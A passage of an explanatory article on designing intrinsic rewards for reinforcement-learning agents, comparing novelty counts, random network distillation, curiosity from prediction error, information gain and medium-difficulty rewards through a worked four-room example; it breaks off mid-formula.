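# Designing intrinsic rewards that make an agent learn new concepts and skills

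## What the reward is for, and four rooms to test it on

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a number that scores what it does. This number, called the reward, usually comes from whoever set the task, such as one point for winning at backgammon and none for losing. An intrinsic reward is one the system computes itself, from its own record of what it has seen, predicted and managed to do, so that it keeps exploring and learning when nobody is scoring it. The idea came from psychology, where researchers wanted to explain why animals take up puzzles of their own accord. According to *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the first computational version in 1991. Researchers have since hoped that a machine with the right intrinsic reward would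 build up concepts and skills before anyone needed them.

### Agents, policies and rewards that seldom come

The agent is a learning system that, at each step, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which may be zero. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's objective as the return, which is the sum of the rewards it expects in the future, usually with later rewards counting for less. He also warns against equating the agent with a whole robot or animal. The agent is only the component that learns from reward, and the component that computes the reward can be inside the same body. The learning algorithm works the same way wherever the reward comes from, so a designer who wants a curious agent can change only the reward.

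In many problems the reward is zero nearly all the time. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives the examples of a maze with a reward only at the exit and a robot arm that has to complete a long sequence of actions before it gets any reward. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) describes a small simulated playroom that requires such a sequence. The room contains a light switch, a ball, a bell, two coloured blocks and a toy monkey, which cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is on. Pressing the blue block starts the music, but the agent can see colours only with the light on. So it has to turn on the light, find and press the blue block, turn the light off again and kick the ball into the bell, which takes 14 actions, counting eye and hand movements. An agent that acts at random will seldom complete the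 whole sequence, and until it does so once, it can't learn anything from a reward for the monkey's cry.

The standard remedy is to have the agent follow its policy but occasionally take a random action. Baldassarre considers this inadequate when rewards are sparse. His example is a robot with a camera and an arm but no motor skills, which earns a reward only for grasping and lifting an object. Random movements will almost never accomplish this.

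Intrinsic rewards fill the gap with a second payment. Hou and colleagues give the usual form, which applies at every step:

**total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward**

The task reward, which the literature calls the extrinsic reward, is what the environment or the designer gives the agent for doing the job, and β is a weight that the designer chooses. In the maze, the task reward is 0 at every step before the exit, so only the second term shapes the agent's behaviour until it first gets out. If β is 0.1 and a step brings an intrinsic reward of 0.2, that step adds 0.02 to the total, while an exit worth 1 point adds fifty times as much. Combining the rewards is also a hazard, because the agent maximises the total, which doesn't distinguish the part the designer cared about from the rest.

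*How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, by Oudeyer and Kaplan, distinguishes intrinsic rewards from those that are merely computed inside the agent. Its example is a child doing homework. A child who works to escape punishment has an external reason. A child who works because he hopes for a certain job as an adult has an internal reason, but he still does the homework for the sake of something else. Only a child who enjoys the problems is intrinsically motivated. For machines, the paper defines a reward as intrinsic if it compares pieces of information, such as what the agent expected and what it then saw, whatever the information is about. By this definition, a robot that rewards itself for a full battery has an internal reward but not an intrinsic one, because the reward depends on a particular sensor representing energy.

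Barto doubts that a clean line separates task rewards from intrinsic rewards and prefers a continuum. Baldassarre proposes what is probably the most practical distinction for a designer. Task rewards measure resources or the user's goals, while typical intrinsic rewards measure what the agent has learned, by reading another part of its controller. A reward for learning something should therefore disappear for good once the agent has learned it, unless the agent forgets, whereas hunger goes away after a meal and comes back.

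### What the agent can predict and what it can do

There are two things for such a reading to measure, and Oudeyer and Kaplan sort intrinsic rewards accordingly into knowledge-based and competence-based ones.

Knowledge-based rewards concern what the agent can predict. Most of them need a world model, the part of the agent that predicts what it will observe after an action. The prediction error is the distance between that prediction and what the agent then observes, and the reward is some function of this error. Baldassarre treats novelty rewards separately, because they compare an observation with a memory of earlier ones without predicting anything.

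Competence-based rewards concern what the agent can do. The agent sets itself a goal and tries to reach it within a time limit. It gets a reward only after the attempt ends, based on the gap between the goal and where it ended up, or on how that gap changes from one attempt to the next.

Oudeyer and Kaplan point out that an agent's ability to predict a situation is sometimes only loosely related to its ability to change it, and that an agent can learn to reach goals by trial and error without ever making an explicit prediction. Researchers disagree about whether an intrinsic reward is ultimately for improving prediction or control. As Barto presents it, Schmidhuber's view is that the reward is for improving the agent's world model, and that control follows as a by-product of the effort to predict. Barto thinks that control came first in the evolution of cognition and that prediction is useful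 only because it serves control, as when a forecast lets people carry an umbrella even though they can't stop the rain. He leaves the question open, and it may not need settling here, since a designer can reward either. But the choice determines what the agent will neglect, because an agent rewarded only for prediction has no particular reason to become good at anything it can already predict.

Several surveys listed in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) make the same division under slightly different names. The paper also lists at least two experimental comparisons that covered knowledge-based rewards but not skill learning, so their rankings don't apply to rewards for competence.

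### Skills and concepts that a designer can count

"Skill" and "concept" are loose words, and a reward cannot pay for something that the agent has no way to measure.

A skill here is a behaviour that reliably reaches a stated goal and that the agent can use again. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) puts this in terms of reinforcement learning. A goal is a parameter of the reward function, so changing the goal changes which outcome the function rewards. A skill is then a policy given a goal. The playroom agent stores each skill as an option, which has three parts: the states in which the agent can start it, the policy to follow, and the condition for stopping. An option's policy responds to changes along the way, so, as Chentanez and colleagues stress, an option is not a fixed sequence of movements.

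To measure how reliably it reaches a goal, the agent marks each recent attempt with a 1 for success or a 0 for failure and takes the average. Lintunen and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm, in a system called CURIOUS, that scores itself this way. "Reliably" then means a success rate above a threshold the designer chooses, perhaps nine attempts in ten. Reusing skills reduces the number of choices the agent has to make. In the playroom, an agent that has already learned to work the light, start the music and ring the bell can make the monkey cry with four choices (light on, music on, light off, bell) instead of 14.

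A concept is harder to define. Here it means a reusable part of the agent's model that shortens descriptions or solutions in cases beyond the one it came from. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure this. Participants built patterns on a small grid out of simple shapes, and could save any intermediate construction, such as a diagonal cross, as a "helper" for later patterns. The standard score for a helper is its size multiplied by the number of solutions in which it appears, so a five-part helper used in six solutions scores 30. This count includes the solution the helper came from, so a 20-part helper that is never reused still scores 20. To fit the definition above, the designer has to leave out the original solution, which changes the two scores to 25 and 0.

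That correction matters in practice. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined LEGO-Prover, a system in which language models write formal proofs and store lemmas in a shared library for later use. The system had stored more than 20,000 lemmas, and its reported accuracy had gone up. But in the released logs, only 1,233 lemmas reached the component that writes the final proofs, and only one appeared word for word in a second solution. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each problem its own library, so that no lemma could pass between problems, the system solved only one fewer problem.

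That follow-up test was small (12 problems, run twice), and the logs cover only the last, successful attempts, so some lemmas may have helped indirectly, as examples to imitate. Even so, these figures suggest that neither the size of a library nor the accuracy of the system is a good measure of concepts. A reward of one point per stored lemma would have given the system over 20,000 points, with only one known case of verbatim reuse.

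### When the reward should rise

The intrinsic reward should rise when, and only when, the agent acquires a concept or a skill.

Rewarding acquisition is difficult because acquisition takes time. If the agent were rewarded only on reaching nine successes in ten, the intrinsic reward would itself be sparse. A workable reward therefore has to credit partial acquisition, measured as a drop in error or a rise in success rate. No formula removes the further delay between acquiring knowledge and using it. As Baldassarre notes, the knowledge becomes useful only later, when some task requires it, so the agent is rewarded before it is clear whether the knowledge will be used.

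The second half rules out rewarding the agent for what it already knows or for chance. Chance is the harder case, because on a single observation it looks exactly like ignorance. Hou and colleagues write what the agent sees next as the sum of two terms, one that follows from the state and the action, and one that is pure noise. Error about the first term is reducible, or epistemic, because it comes from a lack of data and more data will remove it. Error from the noise is irreducible, or aleatoric. A faulty sensor, for example, keeps producing it no matter how much data the agent collects. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that some intrinsic rewards mix up the two kinds of error. An agent rewarded for surprise can then stay in front of a source of randomness forever, which the field calls the noisy television problem. Penalizing surprise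 instead risks the dark room problem, where the agent seeks out a place in which nothing happens.

### Four rooms

An invented example lets the reader check a reward by hand. Nobody has run it as an experiment, and its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic.

An agent stands in a corridor with four doors. On each visit it enters one room, its world model predicts what a screen on the wall will show, the screen lights up, and the model updates. The prediction error, measured in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually appeared. This quantity is often called surprisal, as in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026). The error is 0 bits if the model was certain and right, 2 bits if it gave the outcome a one in four chance, and 3 bits if it gave it a one in eight chance. The figures below are averages for each room.

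| Room | Error at the start | What visits do to it | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank room | 0 bits | Nothing | None |
| Rule room | 2 bits | Each visit leaves 90% of it | Reducible |
| Noise room | 3 bits | Nothing | Irreducible |
| Locked room | 2 bits | Nothing at first; once the rule room's error is below 0.5 bits, each visit leaves 90% of it | Reducible, but not yet |

In the blank room, the screen never changes. In the noise room, it shows one of eight patterns at random, so the best possible model assigns each pattern a probability of 1/8, and its prediction loss stays at 3 bits per observation however long the agent watches.

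The rule room's screen follows a rule that the agent can learn. After n visits, the error there is 2 × 0.9ⁿ bits, or 1.8 after the first visit, about 1.18 after five and 0.70 after ten. The locked room's patterns build on the same rule, and an agent that hasn't mastered it learns nothing from visiting the locked room. After 13 visits to the rule room, the error there is 0.51 bits, which is just too high. The fourteenth visit brings it to 0.46, and from then on the error in the locked room falls with practice at the same rate as it did in the rule room. The rule is a concept in the sense defined above because it shortens the agent's work in a room other than the one where the agent learned it.

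A good reward would send the agent to the rule room for at least 14 visits and then to the locked room, and would keep it out of the other two. Once the agent has learned both rooms, the reward should be close to zero everywhere, so that any task reward determines what the agent does next.

The rooms are easier than any real environment, where errors don't fall by a steady tenth, an agent can only estimate them, and learning in one place may undo learning in another. But even with exact errors, choosing a room is not trivial. At the outset the noise room has the largest error, and the rule room and the locked room both have an error of 2 bits, so the agent can't tell from a single visit's error where it can learn. Repeated visits identify the rule room, but they don't distinguish the locked room from the noise room, because the error in both stays flat until the fourteenth visit to the rule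 room. Nothing in the corridor shows that the lock has opened, so the agent can find out only by going back into the locked room.

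## Novelty and prediction error as rewards, and where they trap the agent

The simplest intrinsic rewards use only what an agent can measure on a single visit to a place, either how unfamiliar the place is or how badly the world model predicted it. Neither measures learning, but both take fairly little computation, and agents using either one have got far into games where a task reward alone got them almost nowhere. A more elaborate reward therefore has to outperform them to justify the extra computation.

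### Counting visits

The plainest novelty bonus is a count. The agent keeps a tally n of its visits to each state, and each visit earns

**intrinsic reward = 1 / √n**

so the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The square root has a statistical justification. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, explain that an agent's uncertainty about an action shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of times it has tried that action, much as the margin of error in a poll shrinks with the size of the sample. A bonus of that size lets theorists prove a limit on how far the agent will fall short of the best policy. A bonus of 1/n fades too quickly for a guarantee of near-optimal behaviour.

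In the corridor with four doors, an agent with this bonus always enters the room it has visited least, so it cycles through all four. It makes its fourteenth visit to the rule room between its 53rd and 56th visit overall. By then it has also made 13 or 14 visits to each of the other rooms, where it had nothing to learn. The agent never gets trapped, and it will eventually learn both rooms. But the bonus for the blank room is as large as the bonus for the rule room throughout, because the count doesn't depend on the world model.

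The result also depends on what the designer treats as a state. If a state includes the picture on the screen, the blank room is one state and the noise room is eight, so the agent will visit the noise room about eight times as often to keep the counts level. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) point out in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* that when a screen shows real static, every state is novel, so the bonus never falls.

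An episodic bonus resets its tally at the start of each episode (one attempt at the task, such as a full game), so it rewards the agent for reaching states it has not yet reached in that episode. This discourages the agent from staying where it has already been, and the incentive doesn't fade as training goes on, which can help when the layout changes between episodes. But the bonus is even less closely tied to learning, because the blank room earns the full bonus on the first visit of every episode, including the thousandth.

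### Counts for images that never repeat

An agent that sees through a camera or a game screen rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so a table of counts is nearly useless to it. Bellemare and colleagues get round this with a pseudo-count. It requires a density model, which assigns each image a probability on the basis of the images the agent has seen so far. Let p be the probability of an image before the model trains on it, and p′ the probability after the model has trained on it once. If the model were simply counting, p would be N/T, for N earlier sightings among T images, and p′ would be (N + 1)/(T + 1). Solving the two equations for N gives

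**pseudo-count = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)**

Suppose that one more look at an image raises the probability the model assigns to it from 0.02 to 0.03. The pseudo-count is then 1.94, as if the agent had seen the image about twice. Another look at a familiar image changes the model much less, so if the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196.

Bellemare and colleagues tested whether pseudo-counts behave like real counts in the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent waited for 250,000 frames, walked upwards for 250,000, and then repeated the cycle. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing, then grew roughly in proportion to the true count, although it was only a fraction of the true count's size.

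The more famous test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps, with rewards hundreds of steps apart. Most earlier agents averaged close to zero points. The agent with a bonus based on the pseudo-count learned to travel consistently through 15 rooms within 50 million frames.

*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) then tested whether a better image model would improve exploration, replacing the simple model with a neural network, PixelCNN. Not every network is suitable, because training on an image must not lower that image's probability, and the model must learn more slowly as it sees more data.

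The pseudo-count bonus does reflect some learning. Bellemare and colleagues prove that it is, up to a constant, at least as large as the density model's information gain, or how much an observation updates the model. But the model only estimates how often images appear, not what follows from what. An agent could learn the exact frequency of every pattern in the rule room without learning the rule.

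### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) replace the density model with two neural networks in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. The method has four steps.

1. The designer gives a target network random weights and never trains it. The network turns any image into a list of numbers, which mean nothing in particular.
2. A second network, the predictor, produces its own list of numbers for the same image.
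3. The intrinsic reward is the squared distance between the two lists.
4. The agent trains the predictor on the image, which shrinks the distance for that image and for others like it.

The distance therefore works as a soft count. In a small test with handwritten digits, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit. The more examples of the other digit the mixture contained, the smaller the predictor's error on new examples of that digit. Standardising the images first is crucial because the target network can't adapt to the scale of its input, and its output may otherwise carry very little information about the images.

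The method is attractive because the predictor has exactly one right answer to learn for each image. The agent isn't predicting the next frame, so randomness in the environment doesn't make the problem unsolvable.

Burda and colleagues tried the bonus on six Atari games with rare rewards, running 128 copies of a game in parallel for a total of 1.97 billion frames in most experiments. They compared it with the same learning algorithm without a bonus, and with a version that rewarded errors in predicting the next frame. The mean final scores were:

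| Game | Random network distillation | Next-frame prediction error | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The bonus made a large difference in three of the games and little or none in the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents that received only the bonus and no task reward consistently found more than half of the rooms, and in one run the agent found 21.

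Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suspect that these situations stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. If so, the agent was being rewarded for rare experiences, with no sign that it was still learning anything useful. The bonus also failed to produce long-term planning. To finish the first level, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors and pass up the immediate reward for opening easier ones, which it did only rarely and by chance.

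In the corridor, random network distillation gets the agent out of the noise room because the eight patterns there soon become familiar. But suppose the rule room shows four patterns in an order that the rule determines. These become familiar even sooner, whether or not the world model has learned their order. The agent needs 14 visits to the rule room before the locked room opens, and the bonus may fade long before then. So a novelty reward can stop too early, as well as reward the agent when it learns nothing.

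Noise can also trap random network distillation. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, added a "television" to a simple grid world. Whenever the agent chose a certain action, random values filled about half of its next view. Random network distillation explored this world well without the television but poorly with it. They attribute this to the very large number of different images such a trap can show, because new ones keep appearing and the predictor never catches up.

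The 2018 scores have since been surpassed, but later researchers have mostly revised the method instead of abandoning it, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues still described it in 2022 as a key component of leading systems. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) proposes a successor and identifies two serious drawbacks of the original, which depends on a good random initialisation and loses its signal as the predictor learns to generalise. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses a different problem, that the bonuses can be inconsistent. It draws the target's output from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to analyse how the bonus shrinks. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which the paper acknowledges may not hold when one neural network produces them all. Both methods still measure familiarity, so neither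 connects the reward to the world model.

### Paying for prediction error

Rewarding the world model's error at least ties the reward to the right part of the agent. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trace the idea to Schmidhuber, whose first curiosity reward in 1991 was the prediction error itself. Noise soon proved to be a problem, and his second proposal that year rewarded decreases in the error instead.

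The first version fails in the corridor because it makes the noise room more rewarding than the rule room. Every visit to the noise room earns 3. Visits to the rule room earn 2, then 1.8, then 1.62, and so on, which adds up to only 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 over infinitely many visits. Seven visits to the noise room earn 21. Making the agent more patient doesn't help, because even the first visit to the rule room earns less than any visit to the noise room.

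The agent would still be trapped if the noise room were closed. After one visit to the rule room, the next visit there gives a reward of 1.8, while the locked room keeps giving 2 for as long as the agent neglects the rule. A far-sighted agent even has a reason not to master the rule, since that would open the locked room and let the prediction error there fall. This second trap doesn't depend on randomness. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out more generally, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, that a weak learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or a partial view of the environment can cause the same problem as randomness.

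The best-known attempt to fix the prediction-error reward changes what the agent predicts. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent will never predict the position of each leaf, so an error measured in pixels stays high, even though the leaves don't matter to anything the agent does. Pathak and colleagues want the world model to cover only things that the agent can control or that can affect it.

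Their intrinsic curiosity module does this with three networks. The first compresses each observation into a short list of features. The second, the inverse model, receives the features from before and after a step and has to work out which action the agent took. Training on this puzzle shapes the features, which have no need to encode anything that doesn't help to identify the action. The third, the forward model, predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and its error is the reward:

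**intrinsic reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²**

where η is a scaling factor and the double bars denote the length of the difference. In Pathak and colleagues' experiments an observation was a stack of four small grey images, or 7,056 pixels, which the first network reduced to 288 features. With only this reward, an agent got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

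The filter can remove too much. In the corridor, the agent's action is its choice of door, and the inverse model can identify the door from the room alone, so nothing in the training would make the features keep either room's patterns. The method is meant to drop the noise room's patterns, but it could drop the rule room's too. The agent would then escape the television and might never notice the rule. Burda and colleagues acknowledge in their curiosity study that the features may leave out important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

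*Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020), which uses the name "couch-potato" for the agent's fixation on a television, filters out random images in another way. It trains the features of neighbouring frames to be as similar as possible, so the features of random images should drift towards their average and become easy to predict. If the screen instead changes at every step according to a rule, this training presumably blurs the rule too.

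### The noisy television as an experiment

Burda and colleagues tested the error reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with no task reward and no signal that a game had ended. The curious agent scored more than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games when it used inverse-model features, and in 70% when it used features from an untrained random network. It discovered 11 levels in Super Mario Bros. When a curious agent controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies eventually got so long that they broke the game's emulator.

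The design of the games may be part of the explanation. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at making whatever is new also earn points. In Breakout, for instance, a player who keeps hitting bricks produces ever more complicated patterns of remaining bricks, while losing the last life brings back the familiar wall. Most environments have no such designer, which is a reason for caution about these scores.

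None of the games in that study had shown a clear television effect, so the researchers built a test for it. They started with a maze of nine rooms. The agent began in the room furthest from the goal and received 1 point for reaching it. Agents with only the task reward never found the goal. With the error reward added, agents usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both random features and inverse-model features, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough.

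Inverse-model features failed here because the agent held the remote control. A change of channel reveals which action the agent took, so training encourages the features to encode it. The module therefore protects only against noise that the agent can't cause.

Ordinary games also turned out to contain unpredictable events that trapped the agent as the television did. In the distillation experiments, Burda and colleagues made the Atari games slightly random by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rewarded for next-frame prediction error ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it across, so the error never fell, which accounts for its score of 400. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found another case in Bank Heist, where the player drives through mazes robbing banks.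 The banks move to random positions whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. An agent with the intrinsic curiosity module kept driving in and out and dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also couldn't predict.

### Charging for surprise

If rewarding prediction error draws the agent to the television, a designer might instead make the reward the negative of the error. This idea has theoretical support in the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which describes living things as acting to keep their surprise low over the long run. An agent that knows its surroundings well is seldom surprised.

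In the corridor, though, this agent goes straight to the blank room, where it loses nothing. It would lose 20 in total while learning the rule room, and it would never recover that loss, because later visits there would be no better than visits to the blank room. This is the dark room problem, and real animals don't behave that way. *Knowledge and surprise* (Nagel, 2023) describes rats that explored fresh bedding before eating, even after 24 hours without food. It also describes an experiment in which people sat in a room with pens that might give a painful shock. They clicked more of the pens with an uncertain outcome than of the known-safe and known-painful pens combined.

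One reply is that surprise depends on what the creature expects. An animal that has evolved to expect regular meals will find a dark room more and more surprising as it gets hungry. This answers the objection for animals, but it helps a designer less. To get the corridor agent out of the blank room, the designer would have to build in a fixed expectation of seeing changing patterns, which is a way of specifying the goal by hand.

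Another reply is that few environments stay quiet for long, and an agent that keeps being disturbed has to learn skills to restore order. If something threw the corridor agent out of the blank room at random, the agent would benefit from knowing the rule room. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) proposes an experiment along these lines, in which limited resources make otherwise stable habits unsustainable, but there are no results yet. The disturbances also limit what the agent learns, because it has no reason to learn more than it needs to restore order.

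Nagel draws attention to a third answer, Schmidhuber's, which rewards the agent for getting better at compressing what it observes, rather than for high or low surprise. White noise contains no pattern that the agent could get better at compressing, and the agent learns a dark room's only pattern at once, so neither gives it a lasting reward.

### Subtracting the noise

The remaining repairs keep the error reward but try to take out its irreducible part. The most direct is to have the network predict how wrong it will be. Mavor-Parker and colleagues call their version an aleatoric mapping agent. Its network has two outputs, a guess at the next observation and the variance it expects around that guess, and the reward is

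**intrinsic reward = squared prediction error − η × predicted variance**

where η sets how much of the variance to subtract. To learn the variance, the network minimises the squared error divided by the variance, plus λ times the logarithm of the variance. Predicting too little variance makes the first part large, and predicting a lot of variance everywhere makes the second part large. The number λ controls how readily the network attributes its errors to chance.

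In a test with handwritten digits, the same image followed each 0, and a random digit from 2 to 9 followed each 1. An ordinary prediction-error reward stayed much higher for the random pairs, while the aleatoric reward became about equal for both kinds. In the grid world with the television, the aleatoric agent explored almost as well as it did without the television. In versions of Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders where one action replaced the game's image with random photographs, it did much better than all the alternatives tried, including the intrinsic curiosity module and random network distillation. The method needs little more computation than ordinary curiosity, since one network predicts both the next observation and its uncertainty.

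However, the results can depend heavily on λ. In an early version of the grid-world test with the television on, agents found 92 new states when λ was 0.1 and 5 when it was 1. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also warn that there is no guarantee that chance and ignorance can be cleanly separated, and that variance estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar territory, where an exploring agent most needs them.

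The locked room shows that weakness. While it is locked, its errors look like noise, so the network will learn to predict a high variance there and the reward will drop to about zero, as it should. But when the fourteenth visit to the rule room opens the lock, the predicted variance will still be high, so the reward for returning would be zero or even negative just when the room has become worth visiting.

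Another approach is to train several world models on the same experience, each from a different random start, and reward the agent where they disagree:

**intrinsic reward = average squared distance of each model's prediction from the mean prediction**

The models disagree where data are scarce because too few examples constrain their predictions. Where data are plentiful and the outcome is random, they should all converge on the same average, so the reward vanishes even though every model keeps making errors. The obvious drawback is that the agent has to train and run several models. Disagreement worked despite the television in the grid world, but Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that it failed in Super Mario Bros., and did considerably worse when the television showed random pixels instead of photographs. They suggest that disagreement stops being a good estimate of ignorance when the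 trap contains so many different images.

What disagreement approximates is information gain, this time about how the world works and not just about how often images appear. The agent's beliefs take the form of probabilities over possible world models. Entropy measures in bits how spread out a set of probabilities is, so the information gain is the entropy of the beliefs before the observation minus their entropy after it. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives the form an agent can calculate before it acts:

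**expected information gain = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions**

Two cases from the corridor show how this separates ignorance from chance. In the noise room, every well-trained model gives each of the eight patterns a probability of 1/8. The averaged prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 3 bits, so the difference between them, which is the expected gain, is 0. In the rule room, four models that have not yet learned the rule might each be certain of a different pattern. Their averaged prediction gives each of those four patterns a probability of 1/4, which is an entropy of 2 bits. Each individual prediction has an entropy of 0, so the expected gain is 2 bits.

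Calculating this reward exactly has been difficult because the agent must update its beliefs about every parameter of its world model after every step, which takes a lot of computation for a large neural network. A 2016 method, VIME, approximated the calculation with a network that maintains a distribution over its own weights, but it could compute the reward only after the agent had seen the outcome. Gaussian processes, a statistical method, give well-founded uncertainty estimates, but training the exact version on ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as much computation. Ensembles need less computation, and in a test on a chain of 50 states they did only marginally worse than Gaussian processes.

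The paper also proves that the information-gain bonus goes to zero as data accumulate, provided the agent's initial beliefs give some weight to models arbitrarily close to the true one. Prediction error has no such guarantee in a noisy environment. The bonus can shrink very slowly, though. For one standard class of models, it shrinks as n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d the number of input dimensions and α a measure of how smoothly the environment behaves. If α is 2, halving the bonus takes 8 times as much data with 2 dimensions and 4,096 times as much with 20.

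The experiments used Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to get out of a valley, with added noise that was stronger at high speed and near the valley floor. As the models trained, the expected information gain fell towards zero, while the prediction error levelled off well above zero. Agents that used the learned models to plan for information gain reached the goal within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs. Agents that planned for total uncertainty, including uncertainty caused by noise, did so in 8 of 20. Planning was essential. In a version with constant noise, an agent that did no planning and received the information-gain bonus only after each step scored no better than one acting at random.

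Even this reward has trouble with the locked room. If the models all represent the room as noise, their predictions agree, and the agent expects to gain nothing by going back, whether or not the lock has opened. If their predictions still differ, the agent expects a gain from every visit but gets none while the room is locked. To do better, the agent would need a world model that includes the possibility that mastering one room makes another learnable.

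## Rewarding a middle band of difficulty

Rewarding high error draws the agent to noise, and rewarding low error leaves it in the blank room. A compromise is to reward intermediate error, on the theory that an agent learns most from what it partly understands. This takes little more computation than the simpler rewards, because it still requires measuring only the agent's current performance. Several recent systems in which language models set problems for themselves use the same idea.

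### The Wundt curve

Wilhelm Wundt, a nineteenth-century psychologist, proposed that a sensation becomes more pleasant as it gets stronger, up to a point, and then becomes less pleasant and finally unpleasant. Psychologists now call this hump-shaped relationship the Wundt curve. Daniel Berlyne later applied the curve to novelty and complexity. According to Oudeyer and Kaplan's summary of his work, he observed that people find situations most rewarding when they are between familiar and completely new. Infants also seem to prefer intermediate complexity.

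The idea fixed a weakness in earlier theories, which held that people act to reduce uncertainty. Critics had objected that people also seek uncertainty, for example when they read detective novels.

The curve describes a preference for medium difficulty but doesn't explain it. An appealing explanation for a designer is that the agent learns most from things of medium difficulty, because it has nothing left to learn from familiar things and can't yet make sense of baffling ones. If that is right, the agent can use difficulty as a substitute for measuring learning, which takes more computation.

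### A reward that peaks at a chosen error

Oudeyer and Kaplan turn the hump into a formula:

**intrinsic reward = C₁ × exp(−C₂ × (error − target)²)**

The target is the error the designer considers ideal, C₁ sets the height of the peak, and C₂ sets how narrow it is. If both constants are 1 and the target is 1.5 bits, an error of 1.5 bits gives a reward of 1, an error of 1 or 2 bits gives 0.78, and an error of 0 or 3 bits gives 0.11.

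They also point out the drawback that the designer has to choose the target by intuition. A single target may be a poor fit for the whole environment, since what counts as moderately novel can vary a lot from one part to another. They consider it difficult to make the target adjust automatically.

The corridor with four doors shows how much that choice matters. The simplest version gives a reward of 1 for any error between 1 and 2.5 bits and 0 otherwise. The blank room, with an error of 0, and the noise room, with an error of 3 bits, both earn nothing, so the agent avoids both the dark room and the noisy television.

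In the rule room, the agent earns 1 point on each of its first seven visits, while the error falls from 2 bits to 1.06. The seventh visit leaves the error at 0.96 bits, just below the band, so the eighth visit earns nothing. The reward stops too early, because the locked room opens only after the fourteenth visit. Until then, the locked room's error stays at 2 bits, so the agent keeps visiting it forever, earning a point each time without learning anything.

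An agent that sometimes acts at random might complete the other seven visits by accident. But opening the lock would reduce the reward it receives, as it would with a reward for prediction error, because the locked room would then give a reward for only seven more visits. The smooth formula with a target of 1.5 bits makes no difference here, since after seven visits the reward is 0.74 in the rule room and 0.78 in the locked room.

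Moving the edges of the band helps only if the designer already knows the rooms. Lowering the bottom edge to 0.4 bits would reward all 14 visits to the rule room, but the agent could get just as much reward from the locked room in the meantime. The top edge excludes the noise room only because the screen there has eight patterns. If it had four equally likely patterns, the error would be 2 bits, and the agent would be rewarded for watching the noise forever too.

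### From error to success rate

An agent that pursues goals can measure difficulty by its success rate, p. The psychological model is "flow", Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's name for the pleasure of an activity that is neither too easy nor too difficult. Oudeyer and Kaplan note that a designer could model flow with two thresholds on performance, but they warn that these are fragile and may need adjusting throughout the agent's life.

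A common score that needs no thresholds is

**score = p(1 − p)**

which is 0.09 at p = 0.1, 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 again at p = 0.9. It falls to zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds. This is the variance of a result that counts as 1 or 0, and it matters because many training methods work by comparing attempts at the same task. Ten attempts with five successes contain 25 pairs of one success and one failure. Ten attempts with one success contain 9 such pairs, and ten failures contain none, so the agent has nothing to compare.

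Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, draw on earlier theoretical work for a more formal argument. The distance between the agent's present policy and the best one, measured by a standard quantity called the KL divergence, is at least

**p(1 − p) / (2β²)**

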